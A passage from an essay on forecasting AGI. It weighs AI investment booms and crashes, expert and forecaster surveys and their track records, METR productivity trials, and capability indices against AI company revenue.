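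Computers can now do much of what the project promised, mainly because they learn from data instead of following hand-written logic. The project's funders in the 1980s had a reasonable goal but backed the wrong method. Fergusq makes the same complaint about language models. The history shows that governments and companies can spend heavily for years on a method that can't deliver what they want, but it doesn't show that fergusq is right.

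### Driverless cars

Google began working on driverless cars in 2009. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, counted about $80 billion in investments and acquisitions in the field between August 2014 and June 2017. At the time, many companies expected to sell rides or cars within a few years. Elon Musk predicted for about seven years in a row that Teslas would fully or nearly drive themselves within about a year, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from late 2025.

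Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in October 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. But by early 2026 Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. As of late 2026, driverless taxis are an established service in parts of several American cities, though this is a much smaller achievement than building a car that can drive itself anywhere.

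Working services took longer to arrive than the two or three years someone might have predicted in 2017 from the $80 billion invested. Waymo was already carrying passengers when Argo closed in 2022, so the closure did not mean that the technology didn't work.

### The booms that people remember

These cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how booms usually end. Greenwood and colleagues point out that histories of bubbles mostly describe booms that burst. People rarely cite cases like health shares, which more than doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by over 65% a year for three more years.

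The effect can be large. Suppose historians remember 90% of crashes but only 10% of booms that don't crash. Of the 40 US booms in the study, they would remember about 19 that crashed and two that didn't. They would conclude that about 90% of booms end in a crash, when only about half did.

Britain also had much less famous railway booms in the 1830s and 1860s. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) compares the 1830s boom, relative to the size of the economy, to about $2 trillion of investment in the United States in 2010. Critics reasonably objected that its promoters were extrapolating from a couple of successful lines, but the original investors earned more than the market. The 1860s mania involved about as much capital investment as the one in the 1840s, though less relative to the economy, and Odlyzko found very little written about it.

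Lists of famous crashes give the impression that booms usually end badly. Lists of major innovations have the opposite bias, because they leave out most technologies that failed and so give the impression that booms usually accompany progress. Neither kind of list shows the proportion of technology booms in which the technology worked.

### Would a crash be evidence against AGI?

The October 2025 forum thread that distinguished money as an input from money as an indicator opened with the question of whether people would think AGI was less likely to arrive soon if an AI bubble popped. The poster suspected a bubble because language models weren't raising productivity as investors had hoped, and thought making the models larger was bringing smaller and smaller gains. According to the later forum post, a crash would be "a strong signal that this optimism has been misplaced."

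The commenter who made the distinction was more cautious, noting that prices could fall because of export controls on rare earths, trouble in Taiwan or a struggling company leaving the field. They might change their view slightly after an unexplained crash, but would trust direct information about AI systems more. They also argued that if a crash counts as evidence against AGI, a boom must count as evidence for it.

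The later post's author replied to a similar challenge with an analogy. If computers couldn't play chess, that would be strong evidence that AGI wasn't close, but their being able to play it is only weak evidence that AGI is close. Similarly, AI that couldn't even earn money from office work would probably be far from AGI, but AI that could might still be far from it.

Both sides are partly right. Probability theory requires that

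P(AGI) = P(crash) × P(AGI | crash) + P(no crash) × P(AGI | no crash).

If a crash would lower someone's probability of AGI, the absence of a crash has to raise it, though the two changes can differ in size depending on how likely the crash was. The table shows this for someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and says that a crash in the next three years would halve that chance.

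| Probability of a crash | AGI after a crash | AGI without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 10% | 110%, which is impossible |

People who are almost certain that a crash is coming can't treat it as strong evidence against AGI, because they have already taken it into account. A continued boom should raise their confidence in AGI much more than a crash should lower it. The later post called a bubble "highly probable", so a crash should hardly change its author's view. A crash could still be informative to optimists who didn't expect one.

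The chess analogy also depends on a crash being very unlikely if AGI were close. The earlier booms make that doubtful, because internet shares collapsed while the number of users was growing by more than half, and railway shares collapsed while the network was tripling. Suppose a crash within three years has a probability of 40% if AGI is less than ten years away and 50% if it isn't. If the probability of AGI within ten years starts at 20%, a crash would lower it to 17%, and three years without one would raise it to 23%.

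How much a crash should change anyone's view of AI progress depends on its cause. If customers cancelled their subscriptions because AI systems kept failing at the work, as many users of expert systems did, that would be evidence about capability even if share prices stayed high. If companies had built more data centres than they could fill, or competition had pushed prices below costs, the crash would mostly be evidence about profits. It could still delay AGI by leaving less money for chips and researchers, even if the technology had been advancing as fast as the optimists thought.

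## Surveys of AI experts and the record of their forecasts

Booms and crashes have many causes besides technical progress, so another approach is to ask the people who build and study AI what they expect, as several organisations regularly do. Most experts agree that AI will become much more capable, but they disagree about when it will match people at nearly everything.

### What the main surveys found

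AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest survey. The best-known question is about *high-level machine intelligence*, which is reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which researchers thought this had a 50% chance of happening. The figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site.

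| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts published the results in the last row in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1.

These dates are not the answers of a typical researcher either. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Suppose half of all researchers were certain that the machines would arrive by 2035, and the other half were certain they wouldn't arrive this century. The average would reach 50% in 2035 and stay there until 2100. If a few people then changed their minds, the published date could jump by more than 60 years.

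The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events. In spring 2026 it asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

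The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, or half of 80%. If their probability rises steadily between their figures for 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These calculations are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

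AI Impacts asked about a harder achievement, since its definition includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet its respondents gave an earlier date, 2042 rather than 2050, and they answered more than a year before the panel did. So the two groups disagree by more than eight years.

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey that fergusq cited. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents worked at universities. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

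An expert can doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI and still expect fast progress, or even AGI soon. Suppose an expert thinks scaling alone has a 20% chance of producing AGI within ten years, and that a new method has an independent 40% chance. The expert would answer "unlikely" to the AAAI's question, but would put the overall chance of AGI at 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52%.

Some researchers do seem to think this way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. Of these, 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The two figures add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% of the researchers gave both answers. The sample is too small to generalize much to other researchers.

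Experts also disagree widely about narrower questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. One question was whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was 60%, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% and another quarter at 30%.

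### How the wording changes the answer

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey also estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, reports a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. In the 2024 survey the dates were 2042 and 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

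Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether the researchers really expected machines that were better than people at everything to go unused for generations. Respondents may have been thinking about different things when they answered the two questions. Before the question about all occupations, AI Impacts asked them about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and had them name one that machines would take over especially late. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date.

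AI Impacts also found that answers depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. It asked some researchers for the year by which the machines would be 50% likely to exist, and others how likely they were to exist within a fixed number of years. The second version tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, so the difference isn't due to more optimistic researchers getting one of them.

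A range of years describes the survey answers better than a single-year summary such as "experts expect AGI in 2047". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range. Its combined forecast, from the questions about tasks and occupations, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Surveys are hard to compare over time because they use different definitions. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey they carried out in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that, by some time between 2040 and 2050, machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Forecasts available in 2026 give roughly the same date, but for a harder achievement.

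Even professional forecasters can misreport what a question measured. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel, it asked members what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. It first reported the answers as probabilities. But a member who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and would then have answered 25% for "rapid". After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

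### Who answers the surveys

For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, compared with 15% in its 2023 survey. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

In principle, such low response rates allow large errors. If 10% of the invited researchers reply and half of them expect AGI by a certain date, the share of all invited researchers who expect it could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the others agree, to 95%, if they all do. A commenter called lilly made a more realistic objection under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suggesting that researchers who don't worry about AI may be less likely to open a survey about its future.

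In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitations didn't mention risk, that AI Impacts paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered one question in 2023 reached the end. She adds that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that a few worried activists didn't produce that figure. It is weaker evidence that the choice to reply didn't skew the forecast dates for AGI, because people may have other reasons for replying that are related to how soon they expect it.

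A known bias in who replied would make the published dates too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less research at the conferences AI Impacts uses for its sample.

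### Forecasts that can already be checked

It is too early to score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had been settled. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but that both underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters.

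The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers three tests of language models: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. AI specialists had given the results that models achieved average probabilities of 21.4% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 43.5% on QuALITY. Superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

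They were even more surprised by the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

The specialists gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result favours the specialists' view of AI by a likelihood ratio of 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the specialists understood AI better if the results were independent. They are not independent, because rapid improvement in language models explains all four.

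Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and careers, scored more recent predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). His table includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems; LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming; and the *80% time horizon*, a measure from the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes 80% of the time.

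| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd; the panel's average was well below this) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
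| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the panel made its forecasts, so its members expected it to more than double by the end of the year. It did so months earlier, within three weeks of the survey's start, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results.

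Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. They usually follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of solving a problem grow by the same factor each period. If the odds double each period, a score that rises from 2% to 4% in the first period will reach about 40% after the fifth. Someone who added two points each period would predict 12%.

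The most surprising result may be in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. OpenAI says that one of its models did so in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the proof yet, and Todd thinks doing so could take several years, so this forecast isn't settled. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

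Most of these misses concern the same two or three years and the same kind of system, so they are closer to one mistake than to a dozen, and they don't prove that experts always underestimate AI. If progress slowed next year, forecasters who had corrected for this mistake would start overestimating it.

The heads of AI companies have already made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon. Todd estimates that what they predicted for the next six months usually took between six and 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger, which grades well-known public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as wrong. Those four include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that it would soon write 90% of code. The site chooses especially attention-grabbing predictions, and it can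 mark one wrong for coming true a few months late, so a success rate of one in five is weak evidence about executives' forecasts in general.

### When experts expected too much

Experts have also overestimated how much AI helps people at work. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers used AI tools from early 2025, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

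For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, economists predicted that it would take 61 minutes with AI, machine-learning experts predicted 62, and the programmers themselves predicted 76. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, or 119 minutes on this scale. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them time, and their estimate corresponds to 80 minutes.

The slowdown is uncertain, since METR's margin of error runs from about 2% to 40%. The programmers were also unusually familiar with their projects, having worked on them for about five years on average, so they often knew what to change before an AI system could work it out. They also spent a lot of time checking and correcting its code. A beginner on an unfamiliar project might well have saved time. But even a 2% slowdown is far from what the experts had predicted.

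METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates had margins of error wide enough to include no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because the data left out the people and tasks that benefited most. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand.

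Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes METR's next major finding, in a report from 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary.

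The 2025 trial still shows that people can misjudge how AI affects their work. The programmers had used the tools themselves, on tasks they understood, but were wrong about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down. So a survey in which experts say AI makes them much faster is weaker evidence than a trial that measures how long their work takes.

### Metaculus

On Metaculus, the website that Andrews and Farboodi used in their study of bond yields, anyone can make a forecast and change it at any time. This makes Metaculus more up to date than a survey, but its users aren't necessarily experts. They can also see the community's forecast, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

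In early 2025, the median forecast for the first general AI system was around 2031. It had moved to about 2033 by the end of that year, then to the earlier date of October 2032 by 26 July 2026. The forecast date was then about six years away, as it had been in early 2025. On the same day, the forecast for a "weakly general" system was August 2028.

The four-year gap comes from the definitions. The weaker system must pass a set of tests that includes a college entrance exam and an old video game. The general one must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, which requires a robot. The later date might therefore be too late for someone who cares about AI that can do office work, because slow progress in robotics could delay the general system.

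Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, both well-known forecasters, predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* notes that both moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In autumn 2026 he wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would probably happen in 2027.

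Forecasters should respond to news, so frequent changes aren't a fault in themselves. But if a group's forecasts keep moving in the same direction, an outsider can forecast better than the group by expecting the next move in that direction. The AI Impacts date has moved earlier in each new survey, which suggests that researchers respond too slowly to progress. Three changes among partly different groups are weak evidence, though, and the Metaculus date has moved both earlier and later.

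### Who counts as an expert

AI researchers know how current systems work, but forecasting a date for AGI also means predicting investment, energy supplies, regulation and whether past trends will continue. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the deepest disagreements about AI's future concern nontechnical questions: whether intelligence needs a biological body or brain, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technology as a whole keeps accelerating. They would therefore count more kinds of people as experts. A historian of technology may know as much as a programmer about how often exponential trends continue.

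This argument is strongest for distant dates. It is much less convincing for short-term questions, such as whether a model will pass a programming test next year, where technical knowledge clearly helps. In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists did better than the superforecasters on this kind of question, even though the superforecasters were better trained in forecasting.

Experts' views also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that self-improving AI would lead to explosive growth.

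A survey by Anthropic shows a much larger gap between its staff and the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The survey sampled 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. In a second poll of the public a month later, the share had risen to 44%.

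Anthropic's staff may expect more because they have seen more, including models that the company hasn't released. But many of them also own shares in the company, and people don't like to believe that their work is leading nowhere. In the same survey, 59% of staff said that AI let them finish a suitable task in a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of adults who used AI at work. The staff may be better at using AI, or they may be overestimating how much time it saves. The programmers in METR's trial sincerely made that mistake, even though they had no shares in an AI company to protect.

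Selection could produce much of the gap without any dishonesty or inside knowledge. Suppose 20% of computer scientists expect AGI soon, and that they are five times as likely as the others to join an AI company. The company would then employ 100 people who expect AGI soon for every 80 who don't, or about 56% of its staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns of a similar effect in expert surveys, because people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to work in it.

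Defenders of the insiders can reply that academics have interests too. A professor who has spent decades on a rival method has reasons to hope that language models will fail, and a university researcher without access to the largest computers may underestimate what those computers make possible. The insiders' recent forecasts were also more accurate by Todd's scoring. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while academics and superforecasters were too pessimistic by a larger margin.

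That record covers about 18 months of unusually fast progress, when any habitual optimist would have done well. It would be more convincing if the same people had also correctly predicted a slowdown. Until then, an insider's forecast probably deserves considerable weight for the next year or two, when knowledge of unreleased models is most useful, and less for later dates, about which insiders know little more than anyone else.

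Having outsiders check insiders' claims doesn't completely remove conflicts of interest. METR needs Anthropic's permission to study the company's research, and critics told Mother Jones that this made METR a doubtful check on Anthropic. Many AGI forecasters also know each other and read the same work, so when several of them move their predicted dates earlier in the same month, they may all be reacting to one report.

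### What experts have been right about

Expert opinion has been reliable about the direction of AI progress. Researchers and forecasters expected test scores to keep rising, and the scores rose. When they were wrong about how fast, they were mostly too cautious, so the claim that AI is improving fast is one of the claims better supported by expert opinion. For predicting next year's score on a particular test, a recent forecast is still better than an old one, because the old ones missed the acceleration after 2024.

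Experts were also right that AI wouldn't yet have much effect on the whole economy. Todd, like most of the forecasters on the panel, didn't expect large changes in GDP or employment by 2026, and there haven't been any. They were much worse at judging AI's effects on individual work, at least in METR's trial, where they got the direction wrong. Experts who accurately predict what a model can do on a test may therefore still misjudge how much it will help someone in an office.

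Experts have no track record of predicting when AGI will arrive. Their answers shift by more than half a century depending on how the question is worded, and they disagree about what AGI is. Their answers are still worth considering, because if thousands of researchers who differ in so many ways mostly give AGI a substantial chance of arriving this century, it is hard to justify putting that chance near zero. But the surveys can't justify much confidence in either 2030 or 2060, and anyone who quotes a single year from them should also give the definition and the range.

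## Money and opinion compared with measured AI capabilities

Researchers keep testing AI systems, so spending, revenue and expert opinion can be compared with measured capabilities over time. Two measures cover the whole period since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many tests. The other is METR's 50% time horizon, which measures how long a task a system can complete half the time.

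### How the two measures work

Epoch AI points out that models tend to reach the top of a single *benchmark*, a fixed set of test problems, within one to three years, so no one benchmark can track AI for long. The ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale, so that models that took different tests can be compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses no information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it, so the upward trend is not built into the method.

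Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise around that difficulty.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so every other score on the scale is relative to those two models.

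A benchmark's slope greatly affects how progress looks. For example, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. If a model that scores 20% on both benchmarks improves by 14 ECI points, its score rises to about 83% on ARC-AGI but only 43% on WeirdML. The same improvement would look like a breakthrough to someone who followed only ARC-AGI and gradual to someone who followed only WeirdML.

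Each extra point on the index multiplies the odds of solving a problem on a given benchmark by the same factor. On ARC-AGI, a 14-point rise multiplies those odds by about 19.

If METR measures a model's 50% time horizon at one hour, the model fails half the software tasks that take a person an hour, so it can't simply replace an hour of anyone's work.

### Where the series part

The table compares the two measures with money and opinion. The ECI scores up to 2025 come from Epoch AI, which published the score for GPT-6 Astra separately in September 2026. All the scores predate a change of method in November. Capital spending covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The revenue figures come from Anthropic's stock market filing, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, and the 2024 figure is calculated from the growth rate given there. The last column gives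 the year by which experts saw a 50% chance that AI would match or surpass people.

| Year | Best ECI score | METR's 50% time horizon | Capital spending | Anthropic's revenue | Expert date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 126 (GPT-4) | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | – | – | 2047 |
| 2024 | 143 (o1) | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | $226 billion | $0.4 billion | 2042 |
| 2025 | 155 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | $381 billion | $4.6 billion | – |
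| 2026 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September) | at least 16 hours (early Claude Mythos) | about $820 billion planned | $33.2 billion in nine months | 2050 (another panel, stricter definition, and only if AGI arrives this century) |

The time horizons up to 2025 come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. This correction is small compared with the roughly 90-fold increase in time horizons in less than three years.

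Capital spending grew by 69% in 2025, and planned spending for 2026 is 115% above the 2025 total. The best ECI score rose by 12 points in 2025 and by another 12 in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of about 16 a year. That may be slightly faster, but Epoch's margins of error for recent models are around 3 points either way, so the pace may not have increased. Epoch describes the rise since September 2024 as a straight line of 14 points a year.

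The index did speed up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15, according to Epoch AI, which also finds that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year, so the new method probably contributed more to the acceleration than money did. The five companies' spending has more than tripled since 2024, but the index hasn't clearly accelerated again.

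The growth of spending is therefore a poor gauge of how fast AI is improving, though it could still be one of the causes. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If it takes three or four times as much money each year to gain the same number of points, progress might well have slowed without the extra money. The cost of a point is probably rising more slowly than that, because some of the computing serves customers instead of producing new models. Data centres also take a long time to build, so much of what companies spent in 2026 can't have affected any model yet.

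Expert opinion has followed a different timetable again. The forecast date in AI Impacts' surveys moved earlier by more than a decade between 2022 and 2023, probably in reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which researchers could try for themselves. It moved earlier by only five years between 2023 and 2024, although capability had just risen much more quickly. The best ECI score rose only from 126.2 to 127.6 in the 13 months after GPT-4's release, then rose 15 points by the end of 2024.

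### What customers pay

Revenue is closer to capability than investment is, because customers have used the product, but it also depends on prices, marketing and rivals.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The figure comes from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and companies face legal liability for false statements in these filings. The earlier figures, about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $30 billion in April 2026, come from a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*.

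OpenAI's figure is less certain. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. But *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in November that the company had finished September with close to $50 billion. According to the article's unnamed sources, the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's target.

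The $70 billion and $50 billion figures are for almost the same date, so one may be a mistake, or they may measure different things. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that a company can base its run rate on a single day's revenue, and OpenAI wouldn't tell her how it calculates its own. The Journal describes OpenAI's measure as a mixture of active subscriptions and a yearly projection of recent use. If a customer spent $1 million on a single project in September and nothing in October, such a projection could include $12 million that OpenAI never receives.

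Quarterly revenue involves no projection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports OpenAI's third-quarter revenue as $10 billion, citing an unnamed source, and Anthropic's as about $17 billion. According to the article, the two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, so the gap between them may be larger or smaller than it looks.

These figures don't follow the ECI closely. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by 47% from the second to the third, while the ECI showed no comparable change.

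OpenAI's recent trouble is a clearer case. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two models at the top of the ECI in November, but OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, and people familiar with its finances blamed GPT-6.2's poor reception. Forlini quotes an early tester who preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming, though he was impressed by how well OpenAI's system operates a computer. OpenAI has also been losing customers to Google's new model, Neon, but Google released it only in late November, so it can't explain much of the two months without growth.

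Another reason to expect such a gap is that models with the highest benchmark scores can still produce work that disappoints the people who use it. Epoch tried six models, including the two that led its index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Revenue can also understate how much people use AI. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026, while its revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter. If its average price had fallen by 20% over that quarter, customers' use would have had to grow by about 88%.

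The opposite problem arises when a company sells below cost, since people may buy at a discount what they wouldn't buy at full price. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). Its revenue was about $16.3 billion, so customers covered roughly 96% of its operating costs. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. Four quarters of revenue at its third-quarter level would total only $40 billion. Much of that cash pays for future models rather than for serving current customers, but Anthropic's revenue is still better evidence than OpenAI's that customers value AI at what it costs to provide.

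### How many firms use AI, and how many profit

Anthropic told investors that more than half of the Fortune 500 had each paid it at least $100,000 in the year to September. A large company can spend that much on an experiment, and 250 companies paying $100,000 each would have contributed $25 million, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue. The number of customers spending over $1 million a year is more informative. Anthropic said in April that this number had grown from 500 to more than 1,000 in under two months.

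Surveys of ordinary firms show slower change. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to an August 2026 article by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, based on a US Census Bureau question that stayed the same over that period. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew ninefold in ten months. Most of that growth therefore probably came from firms that already used AI and either spent more or switched from a rival. But the survey counts every firm equally, regardless of size, so it could miss much of the growth among the largest companies.

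Companies have been faster to adopt AI than to find it profitable. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 37% of firms said AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of large companies expanding their use of *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, rose from 27% to 40%. The benefit could have grown without changing the 37%, because McKinsey asks whether there was an effect, and a firm that gained $1 million and a firm that gained $1 billion both answer "yes".

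### Narrow tools can earn a great deal

Some people extrapolate AI revenue growth to a level that only AGI could explain, and conclude that AGI must be near. If Anthropic's revenue run rate kept growing ninefold every ten months, it would reach $6.6 trillion in mid-2028 and $59 trillion in early 2029. The second figure is half of last year's world economic output, which Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at $118 trillion, and ten months later the run rate would be more than four times that output.

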